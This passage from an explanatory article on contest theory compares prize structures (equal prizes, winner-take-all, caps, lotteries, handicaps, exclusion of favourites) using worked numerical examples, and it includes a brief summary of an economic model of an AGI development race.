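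An organiser could instead offer prizes that fall in equal steps, which produce only about 5 percent less effort than nine equal prizes and may be easier to defend to whoever comes first. Nine equal prizes do not suit an organiser who can use only the best entry, because the highest effort is about twice as high in the winner-take-all contest, even though the average is much lower.

Fang and colleagues argue from this result that softer grading curves, which critics often see as lax, can both reduce inequality and increase output. Paying a firm's staff fairly equally and dismissing the worst performers is also close to the optimal contest. They suggest that firms hold promotion contests within divisions instead of across the whole firm. In the example above, a firm that promotes ten of twenty employees would get an average effort of 0.57 from one large contest and 0.67 from ten two-person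 contests, a gain of about 16 percent.

That comparison assumes that the employees are equally strong. If they are not, a contest of two may promote the better of two poor candidates. The comparison also assumes that the employees know they are equally strong, which Baranski and Goel consider restrictive.

### Removing the remaining randomness

Even with nine equal prizes, contestants choose their effort at random, which is wasteful when costs are convex. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, study an organiser who can choose both the prizes and the rule that decides who wins, and who wants the highest total effort net of the prize money. Equal prizes for everyone but the last-placed contestant remain optimal, but the organiser should weaken the competition further, until contestants stop choosing their effort at random.

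One way to do this is to cap effort, so that effort above the cap counts no more than effort at the cap. If the cap is 0.316 in the example with ten contestants, and everyone works exactly that hard, all ten tie and a random draw leaves one of them without a prize. Each contestant has a 90 percent chance of winning 0.11, which is worth 0.1, and an effort of 0.316 costs 0.1. Nobody gains by changing their effort, because working harder doesn't improve their chances and anyone who does less is sure to come last. Since all ten make the same effort, average effort is as high as it can be for an average cost of 0.1.

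This is only 1 percent more than the 0.313 from nine equal prizes without a cap, so the cap hardly seems worthwhile here. Setting the cap also requires the organiser to know the cost curve. If the cap were 0.4, reaching it would cost 0.16, and ten contestants could not all do so without losing money.

If contestants are risk-neutral, a cap of 0.316 would work as well with a single prize of 1, because a 10 percent chance of 1 is also worth 0.1. Equal prizes matter more when contestants dislike risk. Letina and colleagues find that winner-take-all is best when contestants enjoy risk, again with softened competition. They also show that the right amount of luck in choosing the winners can replace the cap, and that this amount approaches zero as the number of contestants grows.

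A cap helps the organiser much more when they cannot choose how many people win. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* studies contests such as university admissions and research funding, where there are very many identical contestants and a fixed share of them win equal prizes. Valvassori Bolgè (2026) finds that, to maximise total effort, the organiser should set a threshold and hold a lottery among everyone who reaches it.

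Suppose half the contestants can win a prize of 1, and the cost of effort x is again x². If the prizes go to the best performers, half the contestants make an effort of 1 and the other half stay out, so average effort is 0.5. If the prizes are instead drawn by lottery among everyone who reaches a threshold of about 0.71, all the contestants can take part without an expected loss, because reaching the threshold costs 0.5 and gives them an even chance of winning 1. Average effort is then about 40 percent higher. The contestants who stay out under the first rule are no weaker than the others; they stay out because the prizes cannot cover the cost of an effort of 1 for everyone.

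Valvassori Bolgè points out that funders use lotteries for a different reason. The British Academy, for example, draws lots among proposals of sufficient quality because good proposals are hard to rank. In the model, however, the case for a lottery is stronger when the organiser can measure performance precisely. If measurement is noisy enough, luck already makes the contest less competitive, and adding a lottery would leave contestants with too little reason to work, so the organiser should give the prizes to the best performers. Even with precise measurement, a lottery is the wrong choice for an organiser who values a few outstanding efforts far more than many good ones.

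### Contestants who hate to lose or can gamble

The case for rewarding everyone but the last also holds when the organiser knows little about the contestants' costs. In Ryvkin and Wu's model, the organiser knows that costs are convex and roughly how productive effort is overall, but doesn't know the exact cost curve. The organiser chooses prizes to get as much effort as possible under the least favourable curve. The contestants are also loss-averse. They compare the prize they get with the others they might have got, and a disappointment hurts them more than an equally large pleasant surprise helps.

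If loss aversion is moderate, the best split still gives equal prizes to everyone but the last contestant, who gets nothing. If it is strong, the last contestant should get something too. For example, if these feelings count as much as money and losses hurt three times as much as equal gains please, Ryvkin and Wu's formula for ten contestants and a budget of 1 gives about 0.11 to each of the first nine and 0.012 to the last. Even then, each contestant has about a 3 percent chance of staying out. A larger consolation prize would make taking part more attractive but leave less to compete for.

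A more serious challenge comes from contestants who can gamble with their results. In Kim and colleagues' main model, each contestant chooses an effort and can then add any random noise to the result, as long as the noise averages zero and the final result is never negative. Their example is the Rainhill Trials, which a railway company held in 1829 to find the best locomotive. A novel design might have performed brilliantly or failed completely, while a tested one was more predictable.

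With convex costs, these contestants no longer need to vary their effort to be unpredictable. They can work at a steady, cheaper pace and leave the variation to the design. Competition between gamblers also makes the expected prize rise in a straight line with the result, up to the largest result anyone achieves, because any upward curve would tempt contestants to gamble more. Everyone therefore chooses the same effort x, which satisfies

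x × c′(x) = V/n,

where c′(x) is the cost of one more unit of effort.

This equation does not include how the organiser divides the budget, so with ten contestants, a budget of 1 and a cost of x², effort is 0.22 whether there is one prize or nine. Without gambling, effort is 0.18 when the winner takes all and 0.31 with nine equal prizes. The contestants also make a profit, since they win 0.1 on average and spend only 0.05.

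The number of prizes still affects how much risk contestants take. In this example, the expected best result is about 1.18 with a single prize and 0.25 with nine, for the same average effort. A single prize therefore suits an organiser who wants one excellent locomotive, but not one who wants reliable results from everybody. Kim and colleagues show that winner-take-all also maximises average effort when costs are concave, or when they switch once between convex and concave.

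*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for contestants who choose the whole range of their possible results at a cost. It finds that more unequal prizes make results better on average but riskier. This is consistent with *Turning Up the Heat* because Whitmeyer assumes that the direct cost of a better result is concave.

When contestants can take risks with their results instead of varying how hard they work, convex costs no longer make effort fall in scaled-up contests. The equation depends on the number of contestants only through V/n, the prize money per contestant, so effort stays the same if the budget grows in proportion to the number of contestants. With a cost of x², each contestant's effort is 0.5 with two contestants and a budget of 1, and still 0.5 with twenty contestants and a single prize of 10. If newcomers join and the budget stays at 1,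 each contestant still makes less effort, and with ten contestants it falls to 0.22.

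## Which contestants drop out when strengths differ and are known

When contestants differ in strength and everyone knows by how much, the theory predicts which of them drop out. If they are equally strong, some may still stay out, but the theory does not predict which. In a contest for one prize with linear costs, the two strongest compete and the others make no effort, however many there are. A newcomer therefore changes nothing unless it is strong enough to displace one of those two. A newcomer much stronger than everyone else can reduce total effort.

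### Why only the two strongest compete

Suppose firms A, B and C value a licence at v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₁ > v₂ > v₃. B never spends more than v₂, because it would lose money even if it won. A can therefore win for certain by spending slightly more than v₂, so A's expected payoff is at least v₁ − v₂.

A and B cannot both expect a profit, because whichever of them makes the lowest bids almost never wins with them. Since A expects a profit, B's expected payoff must be zero. A must sometimes bid close to v₂, or B could profit by outbidding A's highest bid. A bid of v₂ wins for certain and leaves A with v₁ − v₂, so A's expected payoff from each bid it makes is v₁ − v₂.

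These payoffs determine how both firms bid. A's bids must leave B with zero, whatever amount b it spends:

v₂ × F_A(b) − b = 0, so F_A(b) = b/v₂.

B's bids must leave A with v₁ − v₂:

v₁ × F_B(b) − b = v₁ − v₂, so F_B(b) = (v₁ − v₂ + b)/v₁.

A is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to v₂. B bids zero with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, and otherwise it too is equally likely to bid any amount up to v₂. A therefore spends v₂/2 on average and B spends v₂/2 multiplied by v₂/v₁, so

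total effort = (v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁).

C would lose money by joining. A bid of b beats A with probability b/v₂, so even if B always stayed out, C could expect to win only b × v₃/v₂, which is less than b. The same holds for every weaker firm. Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley and state that it is the only one when the three highest values differ.

A's average effort depends on B's value, not A's own, because A's bids have to make B indifferent between bidding and dropping out. If A valued the licence at 1,000 instead of 100, it would spend the same on average, and B would drop out more often.

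### When a newcomer lowers total effort

If two firms value the licence at 50 and 48, the weaker one drops out only 4 percent of the time because the values are almost equal. The firms spend 24 and 23 on average, or about 47 in total.

When a rival that values the licence at 100 joins, the firm with a value of 48 drops out altogether. The firm with a value of 50 becomes the weaker of the two active firms, drops out half the time, and spends 12.5 on average. The newcomer spends 25 on average. Total effort falls to 37.5, average effort per firm falls from 23.5 to 12.5, and the expected highest bid falls from 31.7 to 29.2.

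The effect depends on how strong the newcomer is:

| Newcomer's value | Firms that compete | Average effort of the firm valuing the licence at 50 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 and 48 | 24.0 | 47.0 |
| 49 | 50 and 49 | 24.5 | 48.5 |
| 55 | 55 and 50 | 22.7 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 100 and 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 500 | 500 and 50 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

A newcomer with a value between 48 and about 57 raises total effort, because it replaces the firm at 48 without being much stronger than the firm at 50. A stronger newcomer lowers total effort, but it stays above 25 however strong the newcomer is, because the newcomer still has to compete with the firm at 50.

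Newcomers can also make the strongest contestant try harder. If two firms value the licence at 100 and 40, the stronger one spends 20 on average and the weaker one 8. When a firm with a value of 80 joins, the strongest firm doubles its average spending to 40 because it now has a stronger rival. The newcomer spends 32 on average, and the firm with a value of 40 drops out. Total effort rises from 28 to 72, and the average per firm rises from 14 to 24, counting the firm that dropped out. With equally strong contestants and a fixed prize, a newcomer always lowers average effort.

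If several contestants tie as second strongest, there are again infinitely many equilibria. Baye and colleagues give the example of a regulator who will either grant a monopoly to one of several firms or, if a consumer group lobbies hardest, keep prices at cost. The consumers have more at stake than any one firm, because under a monopoly they would lose the amount the monopolist gains in profit, plus the value of the purchases they would give up at the higher price.

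Suppose winning is worth 100 to the consumers and 50 to each of two firms. If only one firm lobbies, total effort is 37.5, as above. If both firms use the same strategy, each drops out about 71 percent of the time and total effort is about 36.2. A regulator who keeps the money collects the most when only one firm lobbies, though the gain in this example is small.

### Excluding the favourite

If a very strong newcomer lowers total effort, an organiser can raise total effort by keeping that contestant out. Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries published this result, called the exclusion principle, in 1993. In the example above, barring the firm with a value of 100 raises total lobbying from 37.5 to 47.

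In *Rigging the lobbying process* (2008, a reprint of the 1993 article), Baye, Kovenock and Vries use the principle to explain why politicians often announce a shortlist of finalists before awarding a contract or other favour. The shortlist may leave out the candidate who values the favour most.

An organiser who wants the most total effort only has to decide how many of the strongest contestants to exclude. Excluding the second-strongest while keeping the strongest never helps, because total effort rises with the second-highest value. Excluding the strongest can also reduce total effort. If the firms' values are 100, 90 and 60, total effort is 85.5 with all three firms and 50 without the strongest.

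In the original example, excluding the firm with a value of 100 gains the city 9.5 in lobbying money but reduces the firms' combined expected profit by 48. The loss is larger than the gain because the licence goes to a firm that values it less. When all three firms compete, the firm with a value of 100 wins three quarters of the time, and the licence is worth 87.5 to the winner on average. Without that firm, the average is only about 49.

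The principle also assumes that the organiser must give the prize to the highest bidder. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, show that a politician can do better by handicapping the strongest contestant. That contestant wins only by outbidding every rival by a margin announced in advance. Otherwise, the highest other bidder wins.

If the margin is slightly under 50, the firm with a value of 100 adds the margin to every bid, and the firm with a value of 50 bids as before. Each firm wins as often as it did without the handicap, but total effort rises to almost 87.5. Under this rule, excluding the strongest contestant never increases total effort. Gale and Stegeman suggest that shortlists may have a more ordinary explanation, such as the cost of examining every candidate closely.

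To set a handicap, the organiser must know who is strongest and by how much, and must be free to treat contestants differently. A city bound by public procurement rules may not have that freedom.

### When two contestants are enough

A firm or government that wants an innovation often cannot verify how hard suppliers work or prove in court how good the result is, so it cannot write a contract that pays for effort or quality. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) finds that, in a large class of contests, such a buyer does best to invite just two suppliers, let them innovate, and then have each bid the prize it wants for its innovation. If one supplier is more efficient, the paper finds that the buyer should handicap the more efficient one.

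The simpler all-pay contest suggests why two contestants may be enough. With unequal contestants and one prize, a third either stays out or displaces one of the other two. With equal contestants, a third adds nothing to total effort and lowers the expected highest effort from 67 to 60 percent of the prize. A buyer who needs only one good design and already knows whom to invite therefore gains little from having many contestants.

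The best contest also depends on whether the buyer can favour one supplier. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025) consider suppliers with different specialities and a buyer who wants a variety of approaches. They find that an auction is best if the buyer can discriminate between suppliers, but that otherwise the buyer may prefer to offer a fixed prize.

### Whether inequality always discourages effort

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the "discouragement effect" has no robust theoretical basis. This is the idea that a weaker contestant sees little chance of winning and tries less, so the stronger one can relax too. Economists often use it, along with results like those above, to argue for a level playing field. Drugov and Ryvkin study two-player contests in which luck usually plays a part and each player chooses a single effort level rather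 than randomizing. In some of these models, total effort rises as the players become less equal, while in others the result depends on how the inequality arises.

Tullock's lottery is an example of the second possibility. In it, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two contestants, total effort is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). The table compares the lottery with the all-pay contest.

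| Values of the two contestants | Total effort in a lottery | Total effort in an all-pay contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 60 and 40 | 24.0 | 33.3 |
| 75 and 37.5 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

Moving from equal values to unequal ones lowers total effort in every row for the all-pay contest, but in the lottery it can lower total effort, leave it unchanged or raise it. The all-pay result is general for two contestants with linear costs, because the formula for total effort shows that it falls whenever the stronger contestant's value rises or the weaker one's falls.

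Drugov and Ryvkin leave all-pay contests out of their analysis, so their objection does not overturn the exclusion principle. But it does mean the principle may fail when luck affects who wins, as luck does in most real contests.

In an all-pay contest, a gap in strength can reduce the weaker contestant's effort without reducing the stronger one's, so the usual story is only half right. If two contestants each value the prize at 50 and one's valuation then rises to 100, its rival's average effort halves, but its own stays at 25. The evidence from sport that Drugov and Ryvkin cite is also mixed. A star's presence seems to hurt the performance of other golfers and chess players but to help sprinters and swimmers.

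### How an extra prize brings in another contestant

With several equal prizes, the number of contestants who compete is one more than the number of prizes. Siegel proves this for a wide range of cost curves by finding each contestant's payoff without first working out how anyone bids.

He starts with each contestant's "reach", the greatest effort it could make without losing money if it were sure to win. With linear costs, this is the value it puts on a prize. He ranks the contestants by reach, from highest to lowest, and with m prizes on offer, the reach of contestant m + 1 is the threshold. Any of the top m contestants can secure a prize with an effort slightly above the threshold, because at most m − 1 others can match that effort without losing money.

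No contestant can expect more than this. If one of the m strongest always bid well below the threshold, contestant m + 1 could outbid it and make a profit. But contestant m + 1 and everyone weaker must expect zero, because in any group of m + 1 contestants, whoever makes the lowest bids almost never wins with them. With linear costs, the expected payoffs are therefore

contestant's value − value of contestant m + 1

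for the m strongest, and zero for everyone else.

Contestants weaker than contestant m + 1 make no effort if two conditions hold. First, no other contestant can have the same reach as contestant m + 1, which rules out the ties discussed earlier. Second, at every level of effort, contestant m + 1 must have lower costs relative to the value of a prize than any weaker contestant. If both conditions hold, five firms compete for four licences, whether ten or a thousand are eligible.

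Of the three firms that value a licence at 100, 50 and 48, the weakest stays out when the city offers only one licence. If the city offers a second, worth as much to each firm as the first, the weakest firm becomes contestant m + 1, so it competes too, and the expected payoffs are 52, 2 and 0.

A firm now goes without a licence only if both rivals outbid it. For each firm to earn its payoff, a bid of b must lose with probability (48 − b) divided by that firm's value. Solving these conditions gives the average efforts in the second row of the table. In the third row, the city instead splits a single licence into two, each worth half as much.

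| Licences | Firm valuing a full licence at 100 | Firm at 50 | Firm at 48 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 full licence | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 full licences | 40 | 26 | 25 | 91 |
| 2 half licences | 20 | 13 | 12.5 | 45.5 |

With two full licences, the firm that used to stay out lobbies 96 percent of the time, and total effort more than doubles. The strongest firm never bids below 24, because the other two compete hard for the licence it does not win.

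Part of that rise comes from the larger budget, but splitting a single licence in two also raises total effort, from 37.5 to 45.5. This is nearly as much as the city gets by excluding the strongest firm, and the split lets every firm take part. If the firms were equally strong, the split would not change total effort.

In *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, Siegel (2008) proves that contests of this kind have only one equilibrium, in which stronger contestants tend to bid more and win more often. In the example with two full licences, the three firms win a licence 92, 56 and 52 percent of the time.

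The number of active contestants therefore depends on whether the number of prizes grows with the number of contestants. If a contest with one prize grows from two contestants to twenty, two are still active. If the number of prizes also grows, from one to ten, eleven are active. Half of all contestants still win, but the share who are active falls from 100 to 55 percent.

An extra prize also helps the existing contestants, because they now have to beat a weaker rival. But making the prizes more valuable can hurt them because, as Siegel points out, contestant m + 1 becomes willing to bid more, which raises the threshold.

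The condition on costs fails in Siegel's earlier example of a firm with a good reputation, which is why three firms compete for one monopoly. If the reputation already gives that firm more influence than any rival could profitably buy, there is an equilibrium in which it wins and no firm spends anything.

### When taking part has a fixed cost

So far, contestants could enter and make only a tiny effort. Many contests instead have a fixed entry requirement, such as paying a fee or taking the time to fill in a form. For example, a photographer considering a travel competition has often already taken the picture and only has to decide whether to submit it.

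In *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014) study contestants who choose whether to enter but not how hard to try. In their main model, n people can each enter at the same cost c. Each knows the quality of their own entry but only the distribution of the others' quality. The organiser divides a budget of V by rank and wants more and better entries, as judged by any measure that rises with their quality, such as the quality of the best entry or the total quality of all entries.

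In equilibrium, people enter if their quality is above some threshold. A lower threshold adds entries without removing any, so the division of prizes that attracts the most entrants is best for every objective that improves when entries are added. That division always gives equal prizes to a certain number of top entries and nothing to the rest.

To find out when that number is one, let p be the probability that a given person enters. Someone exactly at the threshold is weaker than every other entrant, and so wins a single prize only if nobody else enters. That person must just break even:

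V × (1 − p)^(n−1) = c.

If there are two prizes of V/2, the person at the threshold wins half as much but can afford to have one stronger rival. The two schemes are equally attractive to that person when p = 1/n, which means that one person enters on average. Below that level of participation, a second prize would usually go unclaimed, so a single large prize attracts more entrants. Putting p = 1/n into the equation gives the condition for winner-take-all to be best:

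V/c ≤ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1).

The right-hand side is 2.25 for three potential contestants and 2.58 for ten, and it approaches e (about 2.72) as n grows. Winner-take-all is never best when the budget is more than 2.72 times the cost of entry.

With a budget of 100 and an entry cost of 50, a single prize is best whenever there are three or more potential contestants, but adding more of them makes it more likely that nobody enters. With three, an average of 0.88 people enter, and nobody enters 35 percent of the time. With ten, the average falls to 0.74, and nobody enters 46 percent of the time. When there are more potential contestants, each person worries more about meeting a better rival, so only those with higher-quality entries take part.

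If entry costs only 10 and there are very many potential contestants, a single prize of 100 attracts 2.3 entrants on average. Splitting it into eight prizes of 12.5, the best division, attracts about 5.6.

The model suits contests in which people either do their best or stay away. Ghosh and Kleinberg cite a field experiment on Google Answers, a question-and-answer site, in which larger prizes attracted more answers but not better ones. The model assumes that extra entries put no burden on the organiser, which is doubtful if someone has to read them all.

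Winner-take-all is a better rule of thumb when entry costs differ between people and the organiser wants one excellent entry. The expected quality of the best entry is then always at least a third of what the ideal division of prizes would achieve.

### A race to build artificial general intelligence

In 2020, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri published a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can solve problems as generally as a person can. Every team pays for its own research, and one winner takes the prize. Unlike in the contests above, the biggest spender may lose, and the problem may be so hard that nobody succeeds. Each team maximises its chance of winning, not its profit, as long as it does not expect to lose money. A team can break even only while the teams' combined investment stays below a ceiling, which is higher for teams with better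 technology or lower costs. The strongest team invests up to its own ceiling, which makes combined investment too high for any weaker team to break even, so only the strongest competes, unless several are tied. If the strongest team maximises profit instead, it invests less and may leave room for a rival.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will compete, perhaps half a dozen, and that a prize for an intermediate result would attract more teams. Their equations support only part of this. An intermediate prize raises every team's ceiling on investment, so investment increases, and it may change which team is strongest, but still only one team competes unless teams are tied. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies are all developing advanced AI models. This is roughly the number of competitors Naudé and Dimitri forecast, but their model's equilibrium fits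 less well, because several of these companies are investing heavily at once and are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength.

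## When contestants know only their own ability

The contestants in the previous section knew one another's strength, but a researcher applying for a grant usually has only a rough idea of how good the other applicants are. When contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', adding more contestants leads most to bid less, many of them almost nothing, and the most able to bid more.

### Deriving the bid

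Suppose n firms compete for one licence. Each firm's value for the licence, v, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, independently of the other firms' values. Each firm knows its own value but knows only these odds for the others. As before, a higher value can also represent a lower cost of effort, and so greater ability.

Suppose also that all firms use the same bidding rule b(v), under which abler firms bid more. A firm with value v could bid as if its value were w. It would then win if all n − 1 rivals had values below w, which happens with probability w^(n−1), so its expected payoff would be

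v × w^(n−1) − b(w).

In equilibrium, the firm must do best by choosing w = v. The derivative with respect to w must therefore be zero at that point, which gives

b′(v) = (n − 1) × v^(n−1).

A firm with a value of zero bids nothing. Integrating from there gives

b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) × v^n.

Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, derives the bids in the same way for any distribution of values and any number of prizes.

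The formula is the product of v^(n−1), the firm's chance of winning, and (n − 1)v/n, the average value of its strongest rival when all rivals have values below v. A firm bids more when it is likely to win and when its strongest rival is likely to have a high value. Adding contestants lowers the chance of winning but raises the strongest rival's average value.

Each firm can make a definite bid and no longer needs to choose one at random, because rivals who do not know its value cannot foresee its bid. With n firms, a firm with value v expects a profit of v^n/n, whereas equally strong contestants who know one another's strength expect only to break even.

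### Most bid less and the ablest bid more

| Firm's value | Bid with 2 contestants | Bid with 3 contestants | Bid with 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.314 |
| 0.95 | 0.451 | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.9 |

A firm with a value of 0.5 beats a single rival half the time, but it beats nine rivals only once in about 500 contests, so it bids almost nothing against nine. A firm with a value of 1 is sure to win either way, but it needs to bid 0.9 against nine rivals, compared with 0.5 against one, because at least one of the nine probably has a high value.

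A firm with a value of about 0.93 bids the same in a contest of two firms as in a contest of ten. Only firms above that value, the ablest 7 percent, bid more in the larger contest, but about half of all ten-firm contests include at least one of them.

When a contest grows from n contestants to n + 1, only firms with values above 1 − 1/n² bid more. Adding a third contestant makes the most able quarter of firms try harder, while adding an eleventh has that effect on only the most able 1 percent.

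| Contestants | Individual effort | Expected highest effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.475 | 0.90 |

Total effort rises with each added contestant, whereas it stayed constant when contestants knew they were equally strong. With n contestants, total effort equals the expected value of the second most able firm, (n − 1)/(n + 1), which rises because a larger group is likely to have a stronger runner-up. Individual effort is the same with two contestants as with three, and falls as more join.

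The highest effort also rises here, although it fell from 0.67 to 0.5 of the prize in the contest between equals. This rise depends on how abilities vary. In one of Yoon's examples, most firms have values close to the maximum, with a median of about 0.89, and the expected highest effort falls as contestants join. These firms are nearly equal, so the contest behaves much like one between equals. In a less extreme example, the highest effort rises until there are four contestants and then falls slowly.

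Nobody with a value above zero drops out in these contests, though many make almost no effort. An organiser can make weak contestants drop out by setting a minimum bid. With two firms, a minimum of 0.25 keeps out every firm with a value below 0.5 and raises total effort from 0.33 to 0.42, but there is a one-in-four chance that nobody gets the licence. Inviting a third firm instead would raise total effort to 0.5. With ten firms, even the best minimum bid adds less than 0.0001 to total effort.

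### One prize or several

In 1902, Francis Galton asked how best to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, study this question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort when contestants know only their own ability. They find that a single prize is best when effort costs are linear or concave, whatever the distribution of abilities, but that several prizes may be better when costs are convex.

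Suppose three firms compete, and the city can offer either one full licence or two half-sized ones. With one licence, a firm bids 2v³/3. With two, it has to beat only one of its two rivals but wins half as much, and the same method gives a bid of v²/2 − v³/3.

| Firm's value | Bid for 1 full licence | Bid for 2 half licences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
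| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

With two prizes instead of one, firms with values below 0.5 put in more effort and those with values above 0.5 put in less. The weaker firms have a realistic chance of winning a prize. The strongest firms can win no more than half a licence, and they can be fairly sure of it without trying hard. The stronger firms reduce their effort by much more than the weaker firms increase theirs, so total effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

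*Increasing Effort through Softening Incentives in Contests* (Minor, 2010) calls these responses the "incentive effect" on the most able contestants and the "discouragement effect" on everyone else. In its example, where the least able contestants have twice the costs of the most able, only about the most able fifth bid more for one prize than for two prizes half the size.

With m equal shares of the same budget, total effort is the expected value of the firm ranked m + 1, the ablest firm that goes without a prize. If values are uniform, total effort is therefore

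(n − 1)/(n + 1) for one prize, and (n − m)/(n + 1) for m equal shares.

A single prize brings more effort than two half-sized prizes, but the advantage shrinks as contestants join. A single prize brings twice as much effort with three contestants, 12.5 percent more with ten, and only 1 percent more with a hundred, because the second and third most able contestants then have almost the same ability.

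This assumes that the number of prizes stays fixed. If half the contestants always win equal shares of the budget, the advantage of winner-take-all instead grows with the number of contestants. With two contestants the schemes are identical, but with twenty a single prize produces 90 percent more effort than ten equal prizes.

The next table uses the same four ways of growing the contest. A prize of 10 is worth ten times as much to every firm as a prize of 1.

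| Contestants and prizes | Individual effort | Effort of a firm with the median value | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 prize of 1 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 1 | 0.045 | 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 10 | 0.452 | 0.00001 | 9.05 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.48 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 1 | 0.238 | 0.206 | 4.76 |

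When the budget grows in proportion to the number of contestants, average effort stays the same among equally strong contestants with linear costs, but it rises when abilities are private. It nearly triples in the third row, though the median firm makes almost no effort. In the last row, where half the contestants still win prizes of the same size, both the average firm and the median firm make more effort than in the contest of two.

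### Very large contests

The pattern that begins in the last row becomes sharper as the contest grows. The table shows firms of different values when half the contestants win a prize of 1.

| Firm's value | 2 contestants, 1 prize | 20 contestants, 10 prizes | 200 contestants, 100 prizes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.009 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.378 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
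| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the limit, firms below the median bid almost nothing and firms above it bid about 0.5, the median value. With one rival, a firm with a value of 0.7 has a good chance of meeting a weak one, so it bids only 0.245. With 199 rivals, it can be almost certain that the weakest winner will have a value near 0.5, so it has to bid just enough to make winning unattractive to firms with values below 0.5.

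Bids also split into high and low in large contests between equally strong contestants, but who bids high in those contests depends on chance, and the winners bid nearly the full value of the prize. When contestants know only their own ability, who bids high depends on ability, and a winner with a value of 0.8 keeps a profit of about 0.3.

The same thing happens in a wide range of large contests, as Olszewski and Siegel (2013) explain in *Large Contests*. With many contestants, a given bid leads to almost the same rank whoever makes it, so contestants in effect choose their bids knowing which prize each bid would win. The exception is a bid at the boundary between winning and losing, where a tiny difference in rank can decide whether a contestant gets a prize.

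Because of this, it hardly matters in a very large contest whether contestants know one another's abilities. In *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) show that average effort in such a contest depends only on the overall distribution of abilities. They also find that an abler set of contestants always exerts more total effort if the contest is large enough. Contestants in a large contest, unlike those in a small one, compete mainly against others of similar ability, so a few exceptional rivals have little effect on the rest.

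In this limit, effort also depends on the share of contestants who win. If a share p win a prize of 1 and values are uniform, contestants with values above 1 − p bid about 1 − p and the rest bid almost nothing. Average effort is therefore p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 if half of contestants win and 0.09 if either a tenth or nine tenths do. If students' values were uniform and their costs linear, a teacher free to choose the number of A grades would get the most effort by giving them to half the class.

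Money prizes are different, because an organiser with a fixed budget can make each prize larger by awarding fewer of them. If the budget is 0.5 per contestant and p is the share of contestants who win, average effort is 0.5 × (1 − p), which is highest when very few contestants win.

### When convex costs favour several prizes

With convex costs, a second prize becomes more useful. When there is a single prize, weak and middling contestants make little effort, so they can easily add more, while the ablest already work so hard that any further effort is difficult. Moving some money to a second prize can therefore raise the total effort of weak and middling contestants by more than it lowers that of the ablest.

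Moldovanu and Sela work out an example with three contestants. The cost of effort x is c × x², and each contestant's c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The best split is about 63 percent for first place and 37 percent for second, but it produces only about 4 percent more effort than a single prize.

They also report that the economist Avinash Dixit used to offer $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. After testing this themselves, they conclude that the pain of clapping is highly convex and recommend offering several prizes.

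With more contestants, the best second prize can be larger than the first if the organiser may award only two prizes. With the same costs and five contestants, Minor calculates that 64 percent of the budget should go to second place. If the organiser only announced these prizes, the ablest contestants would hold back to come second. Minor therefore proposes capping effort and drawing lots for both prizes among the contestants who reach the cap.

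*Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs* (Zhang, 2020) allows any number of prizes and solves the problem for any number of contestants. The next table gives the results when values are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the budget is 1 and effort x costs x².

| Contestants | Best prizes | Individual effort | Total effort | Total effort with a single prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
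| 2 | 1 prize of 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 prize of 1 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 7 prizes, from 0.4 down to 0.005 | 0.18 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 17 prizes, from 0.2 down | 0.13 | 2.58 | 1.77 |

A single prize is best with up to four contestants. From the fifth contestant onwards, the organiser does better by adding prizes and making them more equal. The gain is only 1 percent with five contestants but about 46 percent with twenty.

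Zhang's explanation is that the organiser wants contestants to compete hard but also to spread the cost of effort among them, because small efforts cost little. A single prize does not make competition too intense when there are few contestants, but with more it concentrates too much of the effort among the ablest. With four or more contestants, the best prizes keep the contestants' combined cost at 0.6 of the budget. Total effort still rises as contestants join because more people share that cost.

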